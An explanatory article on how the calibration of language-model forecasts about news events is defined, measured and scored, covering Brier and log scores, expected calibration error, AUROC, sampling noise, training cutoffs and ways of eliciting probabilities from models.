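# Calibration of language models on current events and forecasting questions, and how it fails outside the training data

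## What calibration means for questions about the news and the future

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about elections, wars, court cases and prices. If asked, they will usually give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a parliament ratifies a treaty. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on human judgment, call the forecaster overconfident if it rains on only 70 of those days, and underconfident if it rains on 95. More generally, overconfident probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 given how often the events happen, and underconfident ones are too close to 0.5.

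In symbols, write p̂ for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster is calibrated if

P(y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

for every probability p that the forecaster uses. The condition applies to groups of forecasts. One dry day does not refute an 80% forecast, because one day in five ought to be dry. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, put it the same way: among events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7, about 30% fail to happen.

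People have long disagreed about whether a single event has a true probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a way to correct models' forecasts, assumes that each event has one, that nobody can observe it, and that a good model comes close to it. Lichtenstein and colleagues start from the opposite view, which they take from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a probability is a degree of belief and there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. The dispute matters little for measurement, because on either view a tester has only the yes-or-no outcomes and needs a lot of them.

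### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose that rain falls on 30 of 100 days in some town, and that three forecasters cover it.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days with rain | Days on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 30 of 100 | 70 |
| B | 10% on 60 days; 60% on the other 40 | 6 of 60; 24 of 40 | 78 |
| C | 1% on the same 60 days; 95% on the same 40 | 6 of 60; 24 of 40 | 78 |

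Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella, because the 30% is only the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Forecaster B is also calibrated, and it has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to days when it rains than to days when it doesn't. Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as B does and is right equally often, so it has the same discrimination and accuracy. But C is miscalibrated, since it rained on only 60% of the days it marked 95%.

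*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same distinctions for language models. A model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone tell which answers are right. A model that inflates all its probabilities by an equal amount still ranks good and bad answers in the same order, but the probabilities no longer match how often it is right. The usual aim in forecasting, which Xu and colleagues adopt, is therefore to give probabilities as far from the middle as the evidence allows while keeping them calibrated.

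### Where the idea comes from

Meteorologists were the first to study calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number showing how certain the forecaster was. Lichtenstein and colleagues give his results for 1,951 predictions. The predictions he graded "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for "normal probability" and 78.7% for "doubtful". The grades were in the right order, but a reader could hardly have guessed that "doubtful" meant a nearly 80% chance, which is a good argument for stating percentages.

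Percentage forecasts of rain reached the American public in 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing them. The National Weather Service took them nationwide in 1965, according to Winkler and Murphy (1975) in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. Rain forecasts from across the country for 1967–68 were well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.03 between stated probability and observed frequency for the nearest forecast period. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with laboratory studies, in which most people overestimated how much they knew. Weather forecasters had practised with probabilities for years and got feedback from the next day's weather.

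Political experts rarely get feedback of that kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting their predictions in the mid-1980s, according to *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. The resulting study covered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not. Collins's notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political judgment*, explain that Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately, so an expert who avoided confident predictions could do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Collins's separate review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts.

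A more hopeful result came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, sponsored from 2011. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them 199 geopolitical questions over two years. After the first year, the project placed its 60 best performers, the top 2%, in five elite teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). These superforecasters, now the human standard in many tests of language models, beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. They were better calibrated than ordinary volunteers who had also had training and a team, but Mellers and colleagues attributed much of their advantage to discrimination. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an overview of the forecasting literature,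 favours the hypothesis that training mostly improves calibration while knowledge of the subject mostly improves discrimination.

### Why anyone who acts on a probability needs calibration

A firm can pay $10,000 to insure a cargo against a loss of $100,000. Insuring saves money on average if the chance of loss is above 10%. A forecaster puts that chance at 2%, so the firm doesn't insure. But suppose events the forecaster puts at 2% happen 15% of the time, as did events that Tetlock's experts considered nearly impossible. Across 100 such cargoes, the firm would save $1 million in premiums and lose $1.5 million in goods. Good discrimination would not have prevented this. The forecaster may have ranked every risky cargo above every safe one, but the firm decides by comparing the forecast probability with 10%, and 2% was too low.

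Calibration also matters for software that acts on a model's output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that automated multi-step systems often use a confidence figure to determine whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop. Buyers of these models have little public information about calibration. The two researchers checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere, and note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did cover calibration.

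### Confidence in an answer, and the probability of an event

Research on language models has mostly measured confidence, the probability that one's own answer is correct. This differs slightly from a forecast, which gives the probability of an event. For example, a person who is asked what absinthe is can say how likely their answer is to be right, whereas a person who is asked about rain tomorrow can give its probability without first choosing an answer. On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the chosen answer should never fall below 50%, while the probability of an event can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

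One can convert the probability of an event into confidence in a yes-or-no answer. A model that gives an event a 10% chance, and so answers "no", has 90% confidence in that answer. But the conversion can hide errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1951 study of eight forecasters in Salt Lake City whose rain probabilities were too high across most of the scale, perhaps because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than unexpected rain. Restated as confidence, such forecasts are underconfident when the answer is "no rain" and overconfident when it is "rain". Averaging the two partly cancels the errors and hides the bias towards rain.

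Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, when an answer exists and more training data or a search would supply it. The rest is irreducible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate this with ambiguous questions, but forecasts are irreducibly uncertain mainly because the event has not happened yet and depends on things nobody can find out.

Mellers and colleagues describe a tournament question from September 2011 on whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams had a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for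 untrained people working alone. The score is a squared-error penalty that ran from 0 to 2 in this tournament. The outcome does not make 20% a bad forecast in September, because forecasters could not have foreseen the stabbing by reading more.

### The training cutoff and three kinds of question

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, which its developer reports as the training cutoff. The effective cutoff, where the model's knowledge actually ends, can differ. For example, in October 2026 a user might ask a model with a training cutoff at the end of 2025 about Italian politics.

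The tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The question is worded as a forecast, but he resigned in November 2011, before the model's training cutoff, and the training data contain many reports of it. Any uncertainty therefore comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A calibrated model should give a probability close to 100%, reduced only as much as its record of misremembering such facts warrants. It should be less confident about an obscure by-election from the same year.

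Now the user asks whether Italy's prime minister left office between January and June 2026. The outcome was reported after the cutoff, so it isn't in the training data. A model with a search tool should look it up. Without one, it should treat the question as a forecast made at the end of 2025, based on how often Italian governments fall within six months and how secure this one looked. It should be nearly certain either way only if it has unusually strong evidence from before the cutoff.

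Whether the prime minister will leave office before 1 January 2028 is still open. Search helps by finding recent polls and news of coalition quarrels, but it cannot find the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model abstain when uncertainty is irreducible. That suits an ambiguous question better than an open one, where abstaining discards the information in the base rate and the news. A calibrated model should give a probability that fits the evidence so far and revise it as the deadline nears. People find this hard. In the tournament, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

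### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions on which developers trained or tuned a model and the questions that users now ask. The model may do badly on the new kinds of question, which are called "out of distribution". Four shifts matter for forecasts about the news: later dates, new subjects, longer horizons (more time between the forecast and the outcome) and different forms of question.

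For later dates, Xu and colleagues report direct evidence from models that accuracy often declines as the test questions move further past the training period. Falling accuracy need not harm calibration, provided that the stated probabilities move towards the base rate at the same pace. Whether they do is a separate question, and the survey lists calibration under distribution shift among the problems for future work.

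For the other three shifts, studies of people show what can go wrong, though a language model need not fail in the same places. A new subject usually has a different mix of easy and hard questions. In a 1962 experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, students and clinical psychologists judged from personality tests whether patients were in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. They were overconfident overall but slightly underconfident on the easy cases, where they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. The same judges would therefore have looked overconfident or underconfident depending on which cases the experimenter picked.

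Even good forecasters do worse at longer horizons. The average error of 0.03 in the American rain forecasts rose to 0.05 for the most distant of the three periods. How fast calibration and accuracy decline depends on the subject. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. It cautions that this might not hold for other kinds of question, because information about the weather is out of date within days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

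Changing the form of a question can worsen calibration even when the subject stays the same. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people to state calibrated probabilities on one task. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Winkler and Murphy studied fourteen professional forecasters in St. Louis over the winter of 1972–73, who gave both the chance of rain at given points in the metropolitan area and the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Their probabilities for single points were quite reliable, but their probabilities for rain somewhere in the area on the same days were on average far too low.

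## Scoring a set of probabilities

Suppose a language model has answered 100 yes-or-no questions about the news using only four different probabilities. All the questions have been resolved, and 44 of the events happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

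The example is invented, and real models use many more than four probabilities, but it is small enough to check every measure by hand.

### The calibration curve and the expected calibration error

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots observed frequency (vertical axis) against stated probability (horizontal axis). A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. This model's curve starts above the diagonal at 10%, touches it at 30%, and falls below it by 10 points at 60% and 20 points at 90%. The curve is flatter than the diagonal, as is typical of overconfidence.

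Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read points below the diagonal as overconfidence and points above it as underconfidence, which is correct for a plot of confidence in an answer. On a plot of event probabilities, the rule reverses below 50%. The point at 10% lies above the diagonal because the model gave those events too low a probability, which is overconfidence that they would not happen.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early calibration table for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He also wanted readers to know how many forecasts fell in each category, because forecasts near 0 or 1 are usually the most useful.

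The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, N is the total, fₖ is the observed frequency and pₖ the stated probability. For the model above,

ECE = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.10.

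So the model was off by 10 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show the direction of the error, or that most of it comes from the forecasts at 90%.

Models rarely repeat a probability often enough to form such groups, so testers sort forecasts into ranges, called bins, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular choice in machine learning was 15 bins of equal width.

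The choice of bins can change ECE a lot. If a tester puts all 100 forecasts in a single bin, the average forecast is 50%, the observed frequency is 44%, and ECE falls to 0.06, because the forecasts that were too low partly cancel those that were too high. Now suppose the tester groups only identical forecasts, and the model varies its probabilities slightly (0.899, 0.901 and so on), which makes no practical difference but leaves no two forecasts the same. Each forecast is then its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and ECE rises to 0.38. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that bins don't fully fix this sensitivity, since a tiny change can still push forecasts across a boundary.

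### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The 30 forecasts at 90% therefore add 21 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.81 = 7.50 to the total. The other groups add 3.40, 6.30 and 5.20, bringing the total to 22.40 and the average to 0.224. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

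Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score and gives a range of 0 to 2. The forecasting tournament in the previous section used that scale, and this model would score 0.448 on it. Readers therefore have to check which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

Is 0.224 good? The usual yardstick is a forecaster who gives the base rate, here 44%, to every question and scores 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464. The skill score is the proportion of that error which the model removes:

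skill = 1 − 0.224 / 0.2464 = 0.09

So the model does 9% better than a constant forecast. This comparison slightly understates the model's skill, because nobody knew in advance that 44% of the events would happen. Brier described this problem in 1950 using an example of ten rain forecasts. The best constant forecast was 30% and scored 0.42 on his scale, but a forecaster who relied on a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44.

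In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, in which b is the base rate:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − pₖ)² = 0.016
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)² = 0.0384
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b) = 0.2464

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so the 20-point gap at 90% accounts for three quarters of it. Resolution measures discrimination and is high when events happen much more often in some groups than in others. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, not the forecaster, and peaks at 0.25, when half the events happen. For this model, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.016 − 0.0384 + 0.2464 = 0.224.

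Siegert offers a simple way to read these terms. Suppose we replace every forecast with the frequency observed in its group, so that 10% becomes 20%, 60% becomes 50%, 90% becomes 70%, and 30% stays the same. The new forecasts are perfectly calibrated on these questions and score 0.208. The improvement of 0.016 equals the reliability term. Perfect recalibration would therefore raise the model's skill from 0.09 to 0.16. A score below 0.208 would require forecasts that better separate the events that happen from those that don't, through more information or better reasoning.

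Squaring makes moderate gaps look tiny, so a forecaster who is off by 10 points on every question loses only 0.01. Such gaps can still be expensive, as with the uninsured cargoes in the previous section, where the forecasts were off by 13 points.

The three parts add up exactly only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. If a tester sorts the 100 forecasts into two bins, above and below 50%, and uses the average forecast in each, the parts add up to 0.2276 instead of 0.224. Siegert explains that the tester has in effect scored a different set of forecasts, with every probability replaced by its bin's average. He proposes computing the terms as differences between scores. Reliability is the model's score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score. This method also works for other scores.

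### Why some scores encourage honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score, according to the definition in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states x, the expected score is

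p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by setting x equal to p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

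Squaring the error is essential here. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the average absolute error, |x − y|, as an example of an improper rule. Under that rule, the forecaster who believes 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so could get a better expected score by exaggerating.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both predict that the event will happen, so they have the same expected accuracy, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

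ECE is not proper. If the model in the example had answered 44% to all 100 questions, its ECE would have been zero, like that of the forecaster in the previous section who gave a 30% chance of rain every day. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that, for ECE and the other calibration measures it examines, replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never worsens the result, whatever the outcomes. In one of its examples, the true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports them exactly gets an unbinned ECE of at least one third, while one who always says 50% gets close to zero with enough questions. Choosing models by ECE alone therefore tends to favor those whose forecasts stay close to the average.

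A forecaster who sees the results as they come in can cheat more subtly. Gokul and colleagues describe a case that works as follows with 300 questions. The first 100 are fair coin flips, the next 100 are certain to come out no, and the last 100 are certain to come out yes. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If 54 of the coins land heads, bad luck gives this forecaster an ECE of about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster notices the surplus of heads and says 50% on eight questions they know will come out no. Now 54 of the 108 forecasts at 50% have come true, so ECE is zero.

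The Brier score has no such loophole, but it is a poor measure of calibration because it doesn't go to zero for a calibrated forecaster. Someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25 on every toss. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) looks for a measure that encourages honesty and also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. It notes that honesty alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that always equals zero gives forecasters no reason to lie.

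Hartline and colleagues found a measure that does both when all forecasts are submitted before any outcome is known. It splits the forecasts at a random threshold between 0 and 1. On each side, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the stated probabilities and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by N², and averages over all thresholds. For the 100 forecasts this gives 0.0052, compared with an average of 0.0016 for a calibrated forecaster who states the same probabilities. When outcomes arrive one at a time, Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can fully achieve both aims, although the possible gain from lying can be made extremely small. Hartline and colleagues' measure is new, and most papers on language models still report binned ECE, which is adequate for describing a model but is a poor target to optimize.

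### The log score and confident misses

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the other common strictly proper rule. A forecast of probability p scores −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so lower is better. Many papers leave out the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the log score.

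They differ most on confident misses.

| Stated probability of an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99.9% adds less than 0.2 to the Brier penalty for a miss but triples the log penalty. The model in the example has an average log score of 0.664, slightly better than the 0.686 for always stating the base rate. If it had said 99% on the 30 questions where it said 90%, its Brier score would have risen only to 0.237, still better than always stating the base rate. Its log score would have risen to 0.852, worse than the 0.693 for answering 50% to every question.

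The choice between the Brier and log scores depends on how much harm a confident miss would do. The scores differ especially for rare events. Suppose the true probability of a coup is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1.9%. Their expected Brier scores are identical because both are off by 0.9 percentage points. Under the log score, the error adds more than five times as much expected loss for the forecaster who said 0.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with rare events, describes the Brier score as suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

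The log score is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of exactly 0, or fails to happen after a forecast of exactly 1 (*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, 2025). One such miss makes the average over all questions infinite. Language models sometimes answer 0% or 100%, so testers move extreme forecasts inwards before scoring them. Turtel and colleagues limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 during training, which capped the penalty at about 6.9. They acknowledge that this softens the penalty for overconfidence near zero. A log score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the limits.

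### AUROC, or how well the model ranks events

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The example has 44 × 56 = 2,464 such pairs. The model ranked 1,501 of them correctly and gave equal forecasts for another 542, which count half, so its AUROC is (1,501 + 271) / 2,464 = 0.72. Changing the 90% forecasts to 99% or recalibrating all four groups leaves the AUROC at 0.72, because neither change alters the order of the forecasts.

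When a model has a poor Brier score, its AUROC helps show whether adjusting its probabilities could help. A high AUROC suggests that the model ranks events well by likelihood but assigns them the wrong probabilities, which a formula may be able to correct. If the AUROC is near 0.5, this suggests that the model has little useful information about the questions and that no adjustment will help.

### How small samples mislead

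Of the 30 events forecast at 90%, 21 happened, and some of the shortfall could be bad luck. The standard error of an observed frequency f in a group of n independent questions is √(f(1 − f)/n), here √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 16 points, so the long-run frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%, a range that just excludes the stated 90%. If events like these happened 90% of the time, a set of 30 would include 21 or fewer about once in 500 tries, so the overconfidence is probably real. The gap at 10% is much weaker evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see four or more events out of 20 about 13% of the time.

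Both calculations assume the questions are independent, and questions about the news often are not. If ten of the 30 are about different seats in the same election, one polling error can skew the forecasts for all ten, and the true margin of error is wider than 16 points.

Noise does more damage to ECE, because ECE counts every gap as positive. Luck that pushes one group up and another down doesn't cancel but adds up. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 questions spread evenly over ten groups, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The observed frequency in each group of 30 misses the stated probability p by a random amount with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/30). For a roughly normal error, the average size of the miss is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Over the ten groups √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.40. The expected ECE is therefore about

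0.80 × 0.40 / √30 ≈ 0.06,

for a forecaster whose true calibration error is zero. Four times as many questions would halve the figure, and getting it down to 0.01 would take about 10,000. The 100 forecasts in the example are subject to the same effect. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave those probabilities would also show an ECE of 0.06 on average, so an ECE of 0.10 is less damning than it looks.

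Roelofs and colleagues found this bias in simulations. They generated outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence levels matched those of a real image classifier, then measured ECE with 15 bins on samples of 200. Over a million repetitions, ECE came out well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests make it harder to tell good models from mediocre ones. When the researchers used ECE to choose between three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, they chose the right method in only three cases, judged by a more careful estimate of the true error.

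The bias is smaller for more accurate models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, provided the model is right at least half the time. Two equally well calibrated models can therefore get different ECEs on the same questions only because one is more accurate.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of forecasts over bins of equal width, because equal-width bins in the middle of the scale often contain only a few forecasts. They also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the noise or using as many bins as possible, provided the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. With the latter method, they picked the right recalibration for seven of the ten classifiers. In the example, the estimated noise is f(1 − f)/(n − 1) for each group, weighted by the group's size. Subtracting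 it reduces the reliability term from 0.016 to about 0.007, so more than half of the apparent gain from recalibration may have been luck that would not carry over to new questions.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure miscalibration without bins. They fit a recalibration formula on part of the data and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. Because they test the formula on outcomes they didn't use to fit it, luck can't inflate the result on average. The estimate tends to be too low, since a better formula might improve the score more. For a tester who wants to show that a model is miscalibrated, an underestimate is better than an overestimate.

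The Brier score has no upward bias of this kind, but it is also noisy, with a 95% margin of about 0.05 either way for the 100 forecasts. The margin on the model's 0.022 lead over the base rate is also about 0.05, so 100 questions can't establish that the model's overconfident probabilities beat a constant forecast of 44%. That would take around 600 questions. The AUROC of 0.72 has a margin of roughly 0.10, which leaves little doubt that the model can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

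### Comparing scores across question sets

A Brier score depends on the questions as much as on the forecaster. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate can answer 5% every time and score 0.0475. If half of them happen, the same strategy scores 0.25. The invented model and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, have almost the same skill score, about 0.09 each, even though the invented model's Brier score of 0.224 is worse than the 0.186 that Turtel and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-120B before they trained it to forecast. Only 28.5% of the events in their test happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204.

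Skill scores don't remove the problem entirely, because two sets with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty. For example, a set has a base rate of 50% if half its questions are of a kind that resolves yes 5% of the time and half are of a kind that resolves yes 95% of the time. A forecaster who can only tell the two kinds apart, and answers 5% or 95% accordingly, scores 0.0475, which is a high skill score of 0.81. Scores also depend on when forecasts are made. Yang and colleagues observe that an event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before the end, so the same models will score better on a benchmark with late forecasts. They leave out forecasts made within three hours of the outcome.

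Siegert argues that the long-run average is often a poor reference for judging forecasts if the data contain trends or tend to stay as they were. He tested this on forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. The forecasts had an error of 0.138, which was 37% lower than the 0.22 for the historical average and 23% lower than the 0.18 for a simple projection from the previous summer. For political questions, the equivalent of that projection is a forecast that nothing will change. Yang and colleagues use prices on a prediction market as their reference, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. ForecastBench, another benchmark, adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question. The safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time.

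### What a calibration report should contain

The best model depends on the measure, even when the questions are identical. Turtel and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each trained with a different scoring rule. One had the best Brier score (0.1648) and AUROC. Another had the best log score and the lowest ECE (0.043), and its Brier score was only 0.0005 worse. Yang and colleagues highlight results for questions that settled before 11 October 2025, where market prices had a better Brier score than four of the five models but a worse ECE than all five. Market prices and models made different kinds of error, which readers can see only if a report separates calibration from discrimination.

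A useful report starts with the calibration curve and the number of forecasts behind each point. Without those counts, readers can't tell a point based on three forecasts from one based on 300. Yang and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both print a histogram with their curves. The report should then give the Brier score, its three parts and the base rate, so that readers can calculate the skill score. If it includes ECE, it should state the number and type of bins, and preferably the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on a sample of that size. A tester can estimate that value by keeping the model's probabilities, drawing random outcomes from them a few thousand times, and computing ECE each time.

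Each score also needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. The tester draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the tester computes the difference between their scores on each redrawn set, which cancels much of the noise because a surprising event usually worsens both scores.

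The tester has to redraw whole questions rather than single forecasts. Turtel and colleagues asked each model 965 questions five times each, for 4,825 forecasts per model, and kept the five answers to each question together in all 2,000 redraws. Treating the forecasts as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow. The same applies to questions that depend on one event. Prophet Arena's 72,136 yes-or-no questions cover only 1,367 events, such as a championship with one question for each team, and the number of events is the better guide to how much evidence the benchmark contains. The bootstrap also can't correct the upward bias in ECE, because each redrawn set adds its own sampling noise to the noise already in the data.

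## Getting a probability from a model

The scores in the previous section are calculated from probabilities, but a language model produces text. Testers usually get a probability by asking the model to write one, reading the probabilities it assigned to the words "yes" and "no", or asking the same question many times and counting the answers. These methods can give widely different results for the same model and question because each measures something different.

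### Asking for a number

Users can ask any model for a probability, even one available only through a chat window. Researchers call the answer a verbalized probability. The wording of the request varies a good deal. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a forecast between 0% and 100%, one that asks in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, and one that warns against round numbers.

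*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of the method. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. Developers had begun to fine-tune models on human ratings of their answers, which can worsen the calibration of a model's word probabilities, so a written number might be more reliable. Xiong and colleagues soon found that the written numbers were often overconfident too, and that their reliability depended on model size. To improve calibration, Tian's group asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and Xiong's group combined several responses to the same question.

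Wang, Ma and Liu tested another variant on multiple-choice questions, many of them medical. When they asked GPT-4.1 for an answer and one confidence figure, its ECE was 0.263. Asking for two guesses with a probability each reduced the ECE to 0.178, and asking for a probability for every option, with the total fixed at 1, reduced it to 0.136. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 72% throughout, so the improvement was in the confidence figures alone. A model can produce a single figure without considering the alternatives, but when it must fill in the whole list, any probability it gives to other options lowers the figure for its top answer. The same request should suit an election with five candidates. It is less useful on a yes-or-no question, where the only alternative is the opposite answer.

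### Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can ask a yes-or-no question and read these probabilities at the point where the answer should begin. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to "Yes", 0.08 to "yes", 0.25 to "No", 0.02 to "no" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. The tester adds the probabilities for each answer's spellings, which gives 0.63 for yes and 0.27 for no, and divides both by their total so that they sum to 1. The probability of yes is then 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

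This method produces a finely graded number without relying on the model to describe its own uncertainty. But the number measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with "yes", which depends on habits of phrasing as well as on the facts. Many closed models don't reveal these probabilities. If the model writes a page of reasoning first, that text has usually determined the answer before the word "yes" appears, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 however doubtful the forecast.

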